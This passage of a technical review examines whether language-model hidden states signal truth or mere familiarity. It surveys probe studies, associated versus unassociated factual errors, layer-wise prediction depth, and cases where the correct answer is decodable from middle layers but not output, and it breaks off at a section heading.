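Besides task type and length, a probe can use familiarity as a shortcut. If a model is mostly right about famous people and mostly wrong about obscure ones, any hidden state that differs between famous and obscure names will predict errors, even if nothing in the network distinguishes a true answer from a false one. To tell whether a probe measures truth or familiarity, researchers need false answers that the model recalls as readily as true ones.

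### The case for a truth signal

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives a reason why a model trained only to predict text might represent truth. A writer who has just stated that the sun orbits the Earth will often call this an old misconception next, while one who has stated that the Earth orbits the sun is more likely to turn to the other planets. A model can therefore predict the next sentence better if it registers whether the last one was true. It may still write falsehoods because it commits to one token at a time. For example, after writing "Pluto is the smallest", it has few true ways to continue.

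The SAPLMA probe uses a model's hidden states to classify statements as true or false. It was trained on statements about five topics and tested on a sixth, using a dataset of 6,084 statements. Its average accuracy at the best layer was 71 percent for OPT-6.7B and 83 percent for LLaMA-2 7B, compared with 50 percent for guessing. OPT reached only 54 percent when it was given some labeled examples and asked directly whether a statement was true. On 245 sentences that OPT had written, SAPLMA's AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.76, depending on the layer.

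SAPLMA may be measuring association rather than truth. For five of the topics, Azaria and Mitchell made a false statement by taking a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34." Hydrogen and 34 seldom occur together in the training data, so a probe that measured only how strongly the model associates them would do well on such statements. A few of their examples separate association from truth, but the results are mixed. SAPLMA gave "The Earth is flat", a familiar falsehood, a 3 percent chance of being true, which suggests it registers more than familiarity. But it gave only 5 percent to a sentence calling Kevin Durant a "basketeer", which they count as a true statement containing a very rare word, and this suggests that unfamiliar wording can lower the score.

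Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns a yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "Yes" ($x^+$) and one answering "No" ($x^-$). It then fits a probe $p$ to the hidden states of both by minimizing

$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

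The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second discourages the uninformative solution of 0.5 for both. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The method's accuracy, averaged over five models and ten datasets, was 71.2 percent, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. The researchers also began some prompts with questions followed by wrong answers. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

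UnifiedQA's hidden states still held information about the right answer when its output had become less reliable. But a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. Imagine a probe that outputs 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" whenever the question mentions an animal, and the reverse for all other questions. Its loss is zero, even though its outputs don't depend on which answer is correct. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that the method does not optimize for knowledge, and its controlled experiments show the method finding other features instead.

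The most direct evidence comes from answers that models wrote freely. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes at different tokens to predict whether an answer was correct. The probes worked best at the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.85 at the exact answer and 0.71 at the last token of the response. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the scores were 0.77, 0.83 and 0.81. Question difficulty cannot explain a rise between two tokens of the same response. Low confidence in the answer tokens could explain part of it, but the lowest logit among those tokens gave an AUROC of only 0.75 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama.

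These probes transferred poorly to tasks that need other skills. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) likewise confirmed the earlier findings only in part, with weaker results on text the models had generated. Orgad and colleagues also found a weakness within a single task. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to recognize different patterns of error. The probes easily recognized questions that drew more than ten different answers, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 across four models. AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Each probe had to distinguish its pattern from all the others, so these scores don't directly compare wrong answers with correct ones, but the signal is weakest where the model seems most settled on a wrong answer.

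### How a model recalls a fact

The usual account of recall comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). They studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". Here, Beats Music is the subject and ownership is the relation.

Recall starts at the last token of the subject's name, where feed-forward networks in the early layers add information about the subject to the hidden state. Geva and colleagues applied the model's final readout to these intermediate states, as the logit lens does. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were related to the subject. Meanwhile, information about the relation moves to the last position in the prompt, where the model produces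 its answer. Attention heads in the upper layers then use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state.

To find out when each piece of information reaches the last position, they blocked attention from that position to chosen words. They set the relevant attention scores to $-\infty$ before the softmax, which makes the weights zero. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 percent.

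The account has limits. Geva and colleagues examined only correct predictions by two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and found that attention heads extracted the answer in about 70 percent of those predictions. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feed-forward networks in GPT-type models but finds that Qwen models rely more on attention to store facts.

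### Errors that follow the same route

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, extended the account to wrong answers. In their main example, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". Obama and Chicago often occur together in training data, and the same association can produce a correct answer to a different question. (Their example of a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is mistaken, because he taught there but studied elsewhere.) By contrast, a model that says the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland may have no stored information about her and produce a plausible city.

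The Obama example is only an illustration, because the 12,293 prompts in the experiment ask for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For each prompt, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to the subject and compared the model's output distribution before ($P$) and after ($Q$). They measured the shift with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$JS(P, Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_v P(v) \ln\frac{P(v)}{M(v)} + \tfrac12 \sum_v Q(v) \ln\frac{Q(v)}{M(v)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P + Q)$$

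It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. A wrong answer counted as associated if its shift was larger than the average shift for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. The counts were similar for the two models:

| Answers | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

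In LLaMA's early and middle layers, the hidden states at the subject's tokens had about the same vector norm for associated errors as for correct answers. The norm was smaller for unassociated errors, by about 5 percent in layers 10 to 15. In the middle layers, attention carried a large update from the subject to the last position for both correct answers and associated errors, and a smaller one for unassociated errors.

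The last position showed a clearer difference. Within each group, its hidden states started with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 across prompts, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. By layer 25, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to how much information about the subject reaches the last position. Each prompt names a different person, so a strong update about that person makes the states less alike. When little of this information arrives, the states stay more similar because the prompts share wording.

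They then tested five ways to detect errors. Each test compared correct answers with only one kind of error:

| Detector | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on subject | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probe on attention | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probe on last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
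| Subject popularity | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

This weakness would not show in an ordinary test. Associated errors make up 16 percent of LLaMA's errors, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.69 on them and 0.93 on the rest would score 0.89 overall.

The last row of the table uses only the average monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article, with no information from the model. Page views do about as well as token probability on unassociated errors. For LLaMA's least popular subjects, 94 percent of the answers were unassociated errors and 1 percent were associated errors. For the most popular subjects, 52 percent were correct, 34 percent were unassociated errors and 14 percent were associated errors. Associated errors therefore rise from about 1 percent of all errors to 29 percent, so detectors are likely to do worse on the people users ask about most, although unassociated errors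 are still more than twice as common for those people.

Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors, and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, the model declined 82 percent of those that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28 percent of those that had produced associated errors. That is about the same rate as for questions it had previously answered correctly, of which it declined 29.5 percent. When it was trained to decline questions with associated errors instead, it declined only 33 percent of new questions of that kind.

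*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports similar evidence from four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Activations recorded before the answer separated famous names from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00. Yet the number of famous athletes, out of 42, for whom all five sampled answers were fully correct rose from 0 in the smallest model to 2, 10 and 19 in the larger ones. The familiarity signal was therefore near its maximum even in a model that almost always got something wrong. Probes trained to separate right from wrong answers about these athletes gave inconsistent results, with a best score of 0.93 on a very small sample. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) also interprets such signals as familiarity and cites Cheang and colleagues in support.

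### How much overlap does the sorting rule build in?

Cheang and colleagues counted an error as associated when blocking attention to the subject had a large effect, as it often does for correct answers, so some similarity between the two groups was inevitable. They acknowledge this about the attention results, but reply that altering the hidden states at the subject's tokens and at the last position also had similar effects on both groups. They call this independent validation.

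The interventions are less independent than they seem. Information about the subject can reach the last position only through attention. If blocking that path changes the answer a lot, then altering the information at its source, or at the last position where it arrives, should usually change the answer too. The norms of the subject's hidden states are better evidence, because the model computes them before the blocked step and the sorting rule does not use them.

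The geometry at the last position is weaker evidence than it looks. Two groups can each have an internal similarity of 0.2 and still occupy different regions. Cheang and colleagues therefore also report the silhouette coefficient, which compares distances within groups to distances between them. In LLaMA, it was 0.397 for correct answers and unassociated errors, but only 0.002 for correct answers and associated errors. However, the coefficient can be near zero even when hidden states contain a clear truth signal. Suppose that two groups vary independently in each of LLaMA's 4,096 hidden-state dimensions with a standard deviation of 1, and that their averages differ by 4 in just one dimension. A probe on that dimension would have an AUROC of 0.998, but the silhouette coefficient would be only about 0.001, because nearly all of the distance between any two points would come from random variation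 in the other 4,095 dimensions.

The probe scores are a better test. The sorting rule is based on how much an answer depends on the subject, not on whether a wrong answer resembles the truth, so it would not prevent a probe from finding a separate truth signal. If the probed LLaMA states contained a strong signal of that kind, the score on associated errors should have been much higher than 0.69.

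### What could a score of 0.69 mean?

The paper's first version, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025), concluded that models "do not encode truthfulness in their hidden states". A score of 0.69 does not support a claim that strong, and the revised version of July 2026 claims only that internal states "mainly" reflect recall. Across five random splits of the data, the 95 percent interval for the score was 0.66 to 0.72, so something in the hidden states does separate associated errors from correct answers. The separation has little practical use, because at the standard threshold the probe would catch about 120 of 200 associated errors and wrongly flag about 64 of 200 correct answers.

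The sorting rule itself could produce some of this score. Every associated error has a larger shift than the average correct answer, while many correct answers have a smaller one. Suppose that half of the correct answers fall below the cutoff and the rest are distributed like the associated errors. A probe that measured only dependence on the subject, and treated greater dependence as a sign of error, would then have an AUROC of

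$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

This is higher than the observed score, although such a probe has no information about truth. The attention probe's score of only 0.58 counts somewhat against this explanation, but attention weights imperfectly measure how much an answer depends on the subject. Researchers could test the explanation by pairing each associated error with a correct answer that has a similar shift.

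Differences between the questions may also contribute. The probe on the subject's tokens already reached 0.65, before the model had processed the whole prompt. The relation comes first in these prompts, so the model may have begun to retrieve an answer by then. But the probe could also be picking up which relation the prompt asks about, or what kind of person it names. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports an extreme case, on a task about whether identifiers exist in a database. Knowing only which identifier was involved gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, and adding hidden states to the output signals improved the result by just 0.0016.

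In some models, hidden states clearly hold more than the text of the question reveals. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared probes with classifiers that saw only features of the question. On Kazei's own question set, the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B improved the prediction of correct answers by at most 3 percentage points, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, the improvement was 21 to 25 points on PopQA and TriviaQA, and the probe kept about 81 percent of its advantage over always guessing the more common label when it was transferred between datasets. This doesn't establish whether the probe detects truth or only recall. The text of a question cannot reveal which facts a particular model has stored, so a probe that detected only recall would also beat the text classifiers.

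The probe may also be picking up ordinary uncertainty. Cheang and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 200 questions per category, and the consistency of LLaMA's answers separated associated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.62. Associated errors therefore vary slightly more than correct answers, even though their token probabilities are no lower. Or probes may measure commitment to an answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a truth probe on the first turn of a conversation, froze it, and applied it again after the user had replied. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's readings moved with the answer the model kept.

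A real truth signal might also exist for only some of the errors. If a model has stored both the right answer and a misleading association, a conflict between them may leave a trace in its hidden states. If it has stored only the association, nothing there would contradict the error. The associated category can include both cases. A probe that scored 0.95 on 42 percent of these errors and 0.5 on the rest would average 0.69. Hu and colleagues' scientist questions offer limited support for this idea, since their best hidden-state detector did somewhat better when Llama could supply both relevant facts.

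The probe's position may also have lowered its score. Cheang and colleagues read the last layer at the end of the prompt, before the model had generated any answer tokens. Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the answer tokens, usually in the middle to later layers. Applying the probe from Orgad and colleagues to associated errors would show whether the signal improves once the model has written the wrong name.

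## Does a model process an answer differently across its layers when it is wrong?

A probe reads the hidden state at one layer. Researchers can also follow an answer from layer to layer and check whether wrong answers develop differently from right ones. One hypothesis is that a model uses more of its layers when it is uncertain. A transformer runs every layer for every token, so it cannot take longer over a hard question. But it could reach an easy answer in an early layer and change it little afterward, and keep revising a difficult answer until near the end. If so, the layer at which an answer settles would be a reliability signal that needs no labeled examples.

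### Prediction depth

Prediction depth is the earliest layer from which the top answer stays the same all the way to the output. In a model with $L$ layers, where $\mathrm{top}(j)$ is the leading answer after layer $j$,

$$PD = \min\{\ell : \mathrm{top}(j) = \mathrm{top}(L) \text{ for every } j \ge \ell\}$$

Baldock and colleagues introduced the measure in 2021 for image classifiers. In a language model, the logit lens or tuned lens supplies the leading answer at each layer. Suppose that a model with eight layers answers three multiple-choice questions:

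| Layer | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | A | B |
| 3 | C | C | B |
| 4 | B | C | C |
| 5 | B | A | B |
| 6 | B | C | B |
| 7 | B | D | B |
| 8 (output) | B | D | B |
| **Prediction depth** | **4** | **7** | **5** |

On question 3, B first leads at layer 2 but loses the lead at layer 4, so the prediction depth is 5. If the model is wrong only on question 2, the average depth is 4.5 for its right answers and 7 for its wrong one, as the hypothesis predicts. The measure doesn't include the size of the lead, so a lead of 0.26 to 0.25 counts the same as one of 0.97 to 0.01.

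### Right and wrong letters rise together

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, applied the tuned lens to five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Their questions came from 11 families of datasets, and every answer was a single letter or other short label. At each layer, they applied the softmax only to the labels, so the labels' probabilities add up to 1. They then averaged the probability of the model's final choice at each layer, separately for right and wrong answers.

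In all five models, the average probability rose abruptly at a certain depth and stayed high. The rise came at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong, and prediction depths also peaked at similar layers. Wrong answers ended at a lower probability, but that difference is already visible in the output, so it offers no new way to detect errors.

Kim, Yoo and Oh also computed the correlation between being wrong and settling late. Some of the 11 families have several versions, which makes 17 datasets and 85 correlations. Their text says that 80 percent of these are below 0.300 and 97 percent are positive. A count of the values in their table gives 68 and 95 percent:

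| Model | Below 0.300 | Positive | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9 of 17 | 17 of 17 | 0.010 to 0.480 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12 of 17 | 17 of 17 | 0.047 to 0.363 |
| Vicuna-13B | 16 of 17 | 16 of 17 | −0.045 to 0.408 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12 of 17 | 16 of 17 | −0.168 to 0.484 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 9 of 17 | 15 of 17 | −0.083 to 0.464 |
| **All** | **58 of 85** | **81 of 85** | **−0.168 to 0.484** |

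Three of the four negative values come from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The average of all 85 correlations is 0.23. If half of the answers were wrong, and prediction depths for right and wrong answers followed normal distributions with the same spread, a correlation of 0.23 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.63, and the highest value, 0.484, to about 0.78. Wrong answers tend to settle later, but their depths overlap too much with those of right answers for prediction depth to be a good detector by itself.

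### Does the gap grow with competence?

Kim, Yoo and Oh suggest that a model may adapt its use of layers more on tasks it is good at. They measured competence with Cohen's kappa, which is accuracy adjusted for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

Across datasets, the difference in average prediction depth between wrong and right answers grew with kappa in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and both trends were statistically significant. The trend in Llama-3-8B-Instruct narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The two largest models showed no significant trend, which fits poorly with the idea that the ability emerges as models improve.

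Lucky guesses could produce the same trend. Suppose a model knows a share $\kappa$ of the answers in a dataset of four-option questions and guesses the rest at random, and that it always settles on known answers four layers earlier than on guesses. At $\kappa = 0.2$, the model knows 20 percent of the answers and guesses another 20 percent correctly, so half of its right answers are guesses and the average gap between right and wrong answers is only two layers. At $\kappa = 0.8$, only 6 percent of the right answers are guesses and the gap is 3.8 layers. The gap nearly doubles even though the model processes known answers and guesses the same way in both cases.

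### What multiple choice can hide

The shared timing may come from the answer format. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that models handle fixed-option questions in two phases. The valid options move to the top of the lens's ranking in roughly the first half of the layers, and the model chooses between them in the rest.

They checked this with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. The source run classified the sentiment of a sentence as "positive" or "negative", and the target run answered an MMLU question with a letter. When they copied the state at an early layer of Pythia-6.9B, the model still answered with a letter. When they copied it at a later layer, the model answered the MMLU question with "positive" or "negative". If the task format determines the layer where the model starts choosing between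 letters, the model would begin to favor right and wrong letters at similar layers, even if it knows one answer and guesses the other.

Free answers don't have a common starting point of this kind. Gupta and colleagues found that words such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, while nouns and verbs did so closer to layer 20. Correct one-token facts reached the top rank around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama. When the answer had several tokens, the first token reached it around layer 25 in both models. A test on free answers must therefore compare tokens of the same kind, because a difference in vocabulary may otherwise look like a difference between right and wrong answers.

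Kim, Yoo and Oh also use error as a proxy for uncertainty, so a confident error counts as uncertain and a lucky guess as certain. This weakens their conclusion about uncertainty, but grouping answers by correctness is the right way to study how errors differ from correct answers. Averages can also hide small groups of errors. Cheang and colleagues' associated errors, for example, were only 16 percent of LLaMA's errors, so if such errors settled unusually early, the average over all errors would barely change.

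### Errors about facts the model can recall

In an earlier study, *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) found a clear difference on free-form answers. They used more than 30,000 prompts to ask Llama-2-7B-chat for the same facts in several wordings. They then selected facts the model gave correctly for one wording but not another, and followed the first token of each output through the 32 layers.

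With the tuned lens, the probability of right answers was almost zero in the early layers and rose steeply around layer 20. Wrong outputs had noticeable probability well before that and no comparable rise. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves a right answer at a particular depth, whereas a wrong one starts as a guess in the shallow layers and never goes through retrieval.

The logit lens gave nearly the opposite result, with wrong outputs becoming readable only in the last two layers. Both results can be correct, because the layer at which a wrong answer becomes readable depends partly on the lens. The tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, so it can pick up a token that the context already makes likely. The logit lens shows a token only once the hidden state is in the form that the final readout uses.

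To see which components were responsible, Jiang and colleagues measured how far each update pushed the hidden state toward a given token. When the model answered correctly, attention and the feed-forward networks contributed about equally, mostly around layer 20. When it answered wrongly, the feed-forward networks near the end of the model pushed the hidden state away from the correct token and toward the wrong one.

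They also trained a classifier on the probability curves. With curves from both lenses, it separated right from wrong outputs with 88 percent accuracy for the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter Llama models, 87 percent for OPT-6.7B and 82 percent for Pythia-6.9B. The curves extend to the last layers, so they include the model's ordinary confidence in its output. The paper compares results only between lenses, so it doesn't show how much the earlier layers add. The researchers split the curves into training and test data at random, so the same relations, and possibly the same facts, could appear in both.

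A more basic problem is that not all the answers counted as wrong were fabrications. In one example, given the prompt "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", the model replied that this was not clear from the information provided. It failed to recall the fact but did not fabricate one. When the researchers sorted a sample of about 200 errors by hand, only 53 percent named an incorrect entity. The others expressed uncertainty or were irrelevant.

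Many of those replies probably begin with a common word such as "not". Gupta and colleagues found that the tuned lens favors very frequent tokens in early layers, whatever the model finally outputs. The early guesses may therefore appear because the words are common, not because the answers are wrong. The right and wrong runs also used different prompts by design, and a prompt that ends in "It is" can be continued in more ways than one that ends in "in the field of". A cleaner comparison would keep only the wrong entities and match the wording of the prompts.

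### Harder tasks and longer reasoning

If uncertainty made a model use more layers, we would expect harder tasks to do the same. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on everyday sentence completion (HellaSwag), school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (AIME 2024). One measure of depth was the layer at which the distance between the logit lens's prediction and the model's final output falls below half its maximum. For the 7B instruction-tuned model, this was layer 25 of 28 on all three tasks. Models trained to reason at length did not use more layers either.

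Their measures are sometimes unstable, as they acknowledge. For one small reasoning model, the same measure gave layers 20, 1 and 24 on the three tasks. But *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) used causal interventions and also found that depth of processing does not change with the complexity of the input. Both results are about whole tasks, so they do not rule out a small difference between right and wrong answers within a task.

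In long reasoning, the relationship seems to reverse. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, counted a token as "deep-thinking" if its logit-lens prediction first came close to the model's final distribution in about the last 15 percent of layers. Responses with a larger share of these tokens were more often correct. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation averaged 0.687 and was negative in only two.

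This correlation is not comparable with the 0.23 for multiple choice. Chen, Peng and colleagues sorted the responses into five bins and correlated each bin's average accuracy with its share of deep-thinking tokens. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual responses, so even a weak relationship can produce a high correlation.

The reversed sign doesn't have to be a contradiction either. The multiple-choice measure is the depth at which a single answer token settles, while this one is the share of tokens that settle late, out of thousands. In Chen, Peng and colleagues' example, connecting words and set phrases settled early and the results of calculations settled late. A response with more calculation and less filler would therefore have a larger share of late tokens, even if each kind of token settled at the same depth in right and wrong responses.

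### At which layer is the signal strongest?

A probe can work well at a layer even if nothing special happens to the answer there. The layer where a probe works best is seldom the last one. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural-network probe on each layer of several models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*. The best layer was always an intermediate one, but which one depended on the model and the dataset.

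They looked for a way to find that layer without training a probe on every one. Their method uses intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a set of hidden states varies. For each state, they compute the ratio $\mu$ of the distance to its second-nearest neighbor and the distance to its nearest. If the states vary in $d$ dimensions, then

$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}$$

In two dimensions, a quarter of the points have a second-nearest neighbor more than twice as far away as their nearest, compared with only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The observed ratios of these two distances therefore give an estimate of the dimension $d$.

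Intrinsic dimension typically peaked once in the intermediate layers and again, often higher, near the output. Wang, Cao and colleagues propose that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second reflects the wording details needed for the next token. Their rule chooses the first peak that is not soon overtaken by a sustained rise. The table compares this rule with two alternatives by average AUROC across five question-answering datasets. Validation loss is a trained probe's error on held-out examples.

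| Rule for choosing the layer | Llama-3.1-8B, last token | Llama-3.1-8B, end of first sentence | Mistral-7B, last token | Mistral-7B, end of first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.850 | 0.807 | 0.840 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.846 | 0.866 |
| First effective peak | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.869 |

The new rule barely does better than validation loss on question answering. Its advantage was larger on summaries, where it scored 0.771 for Mistral, compared with 0.712 for validation loss. It also saves little time, since computing the intrinsic dimension of all 32 Llama layers took about 10 seconds and training all the probes took about 30.

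The choice of token matters much more for Llama than for Mistral. Reading Llama's hidden state at the end of the first sentence instead of at the last token raised the AUROC by 0.15. Llama often kept writing after it had answered, repeating itself or drifting to another subject, which made the last token a poor choice for the probe. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence and gained only about 0.02. A comparison between layers can therefore mislead if the probe reads the wrong token.

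The word "intermediate" can also mean something quite different. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, report that signals of uncertainty emerge at intermediate layers during reasoning. They use the logit lens to find the leading token at a layer and measure how closely the normalized hidden state $z$ points toward that token's vector $w$ in the unembedding matrix:

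$$g(z) = \frac{(w \cdot z)^2}{\lVert z \rVert^2}$$

A high value counts as confidence. The AUROCs cover only the last three layers of three models, which have 16, 36 and 48 layers. The final layer was the best of the three in 9 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Two layers before it, the AUROCs were between 0.52 and 0.68. These results show that the signal exists slightly before the output, but they don't show whether it is present halfway through the model.

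Liu and colleagues also use the score to change the answer. At each generated token, they push the hidden states of selected layers a small step in the direction that raises $g$. This increased the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 2.6 percentage points across four reasoning datasets, and by 14.4 points on the 5 percent of examples with the lowest confidence. They acknowledge that the method is less effective on confident errors and may reinforce them.

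Steering results for Qwen2.5-3B on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, provide almost no evidence about which layers matter. Steering at lower, middle and upper layers all seemed to help, but even the best of nine steering strengths added only one or two correct answers out of 229.

### How early does a probe pick up the signal?

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) looked for the first layer at which a probe becomes informative. They sampled ten answers to each question from five Qwen2.5 models and trained probes to predict whether the samples would vary more than usual. The probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated anything. They counted a probe as informative once its AUROC reached 0.65 at two successive depths, spaced 5 percent of the model's depth apart.

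On average, this happened 7 percent of the way through the model for factual questions and 28 percent of the way for mathematics. Two details count against reading this difference as evidence that harder processing takes more layers. In 9 of the 11 factual comparisons, a classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at that depth, so the first layers may reveal only what kind of question it is. Within mathematics, the signal appeared earlier on the hardest competition problems (5 to 15 percent of depth) than on school problems (30 to 60 percent).

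For the school problems, the words of the question were less informative. In the 7B base model, the word classifier scored 0.495, about chance, while the probe reached 0.708 at layer 8 of 28. The hidden state at that layer must contain information that the word classifier could not extract. However, the label was consistency between samples, so the probe, like semantic entropy, misses errors that the model repeats across samples.

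*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used correctness as the label for probes on a model that forecasts real events. The probes worked best at layers 19 to 24 of 36, and they scored about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

### What a hidden state contains and when the answer settles

These findings are compatible because hidden states can differ without a difference in timing. Prediction depth depends only on which letter leads at each layer, so two questions can have the same prediction depth even when their hidden states differ in ways that a probe can use to predict an error.

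A probe can also predict an error before any answer has settled. If it detects at layer 2 that the subject is obscure, it may correctly predict that the model will answer wrongly, even though the wrong answer doesn't become the top-ranked candidate until layer 20. The probe's success doesn't mean that the model had already made the error at layer 2.

The same layers can also be active for both right and wrong answers, but to different degrees. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) derives a signal from the span of feed-forward layers that is most active when a model produces names, numbers and other factual content. These were layers 12 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B and 20 to 26 in Mistral-7B. The signal was raised for both true and hallucinated content, but consistently lower for hallucinated tokens. This resembles the multiple-choice result, in which right and wrong letters rose at the same layers but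 the wrong ones ended lower.

In one common case, a model processes right and wrong answers identically until it samples the token that distinguishes them. When it samples G12C on one run and G12D on the next from the same text, its hidden states before the final letter are identical, and only the sampling draw differs. Any layer-by-layer difference between right and wrong answers at that point must therefore come from comparing different questions or different wordings. Once the model has written the letter, the texts differ, and the hidden states for later tokens can diverge.

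## Why is the right answer sometimes readable inside the model but not given?

Researchers can sometimes decode the correct answer from a model's middle layers even when the model gives a wrong one. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) separate two steps at the first token of an answer. Reading succeeds if a decoder can pick out the correct token from the middle layers. Writing succeeds if the final readout ranks that token first among content tokens, so a filler word does not count as an answer. They ask how often reading succeeds on errors, where writing has failed.

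### Three readers

The experiment tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 factual questions, and was repeated on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion. It used three methods to read answers from inside the models, which were the logit lens, a tuned lens and a trained probe. Each method had to score the correct token above decoys, which were answers to other questions about the same relation. If a question asks for a capital, the decoys are other capitals, so a method can't succeed just by detecting that the answer is a capital.

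The table gives the share of first-token errors in which each reader found the correct token. For the first eight models, the shares come from dividing the reported counts.

| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 42% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27% | 39% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 42% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37% | 39% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23% | 33% | 31% |
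| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 25% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26% | 40% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 42% | 31% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28% | 34% | 27% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29% | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29% | 39% | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27% | 41% | 26% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33% | 39% | 28% |

Some of these successes are due to chance. As a control, Ruscio and Thompson trained the same probe on randomly shuffled labels, which should leave it nothing real to learn. In the Qwen3 models, this control probe still found the right answer for 12 to 14 percent of the errors, about half as many as the real probe.

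The set of readable errors also differs between readers. In the first eight models, only 10 to 16 percent of errors were readable by consensus. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 13 percent, compared with about 5 percent if the three readers had succeeded independently. The readers are therefore picking up something in common, but the share of errors with a readable answer depends heavily on which reader is used.

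### How the right token loses

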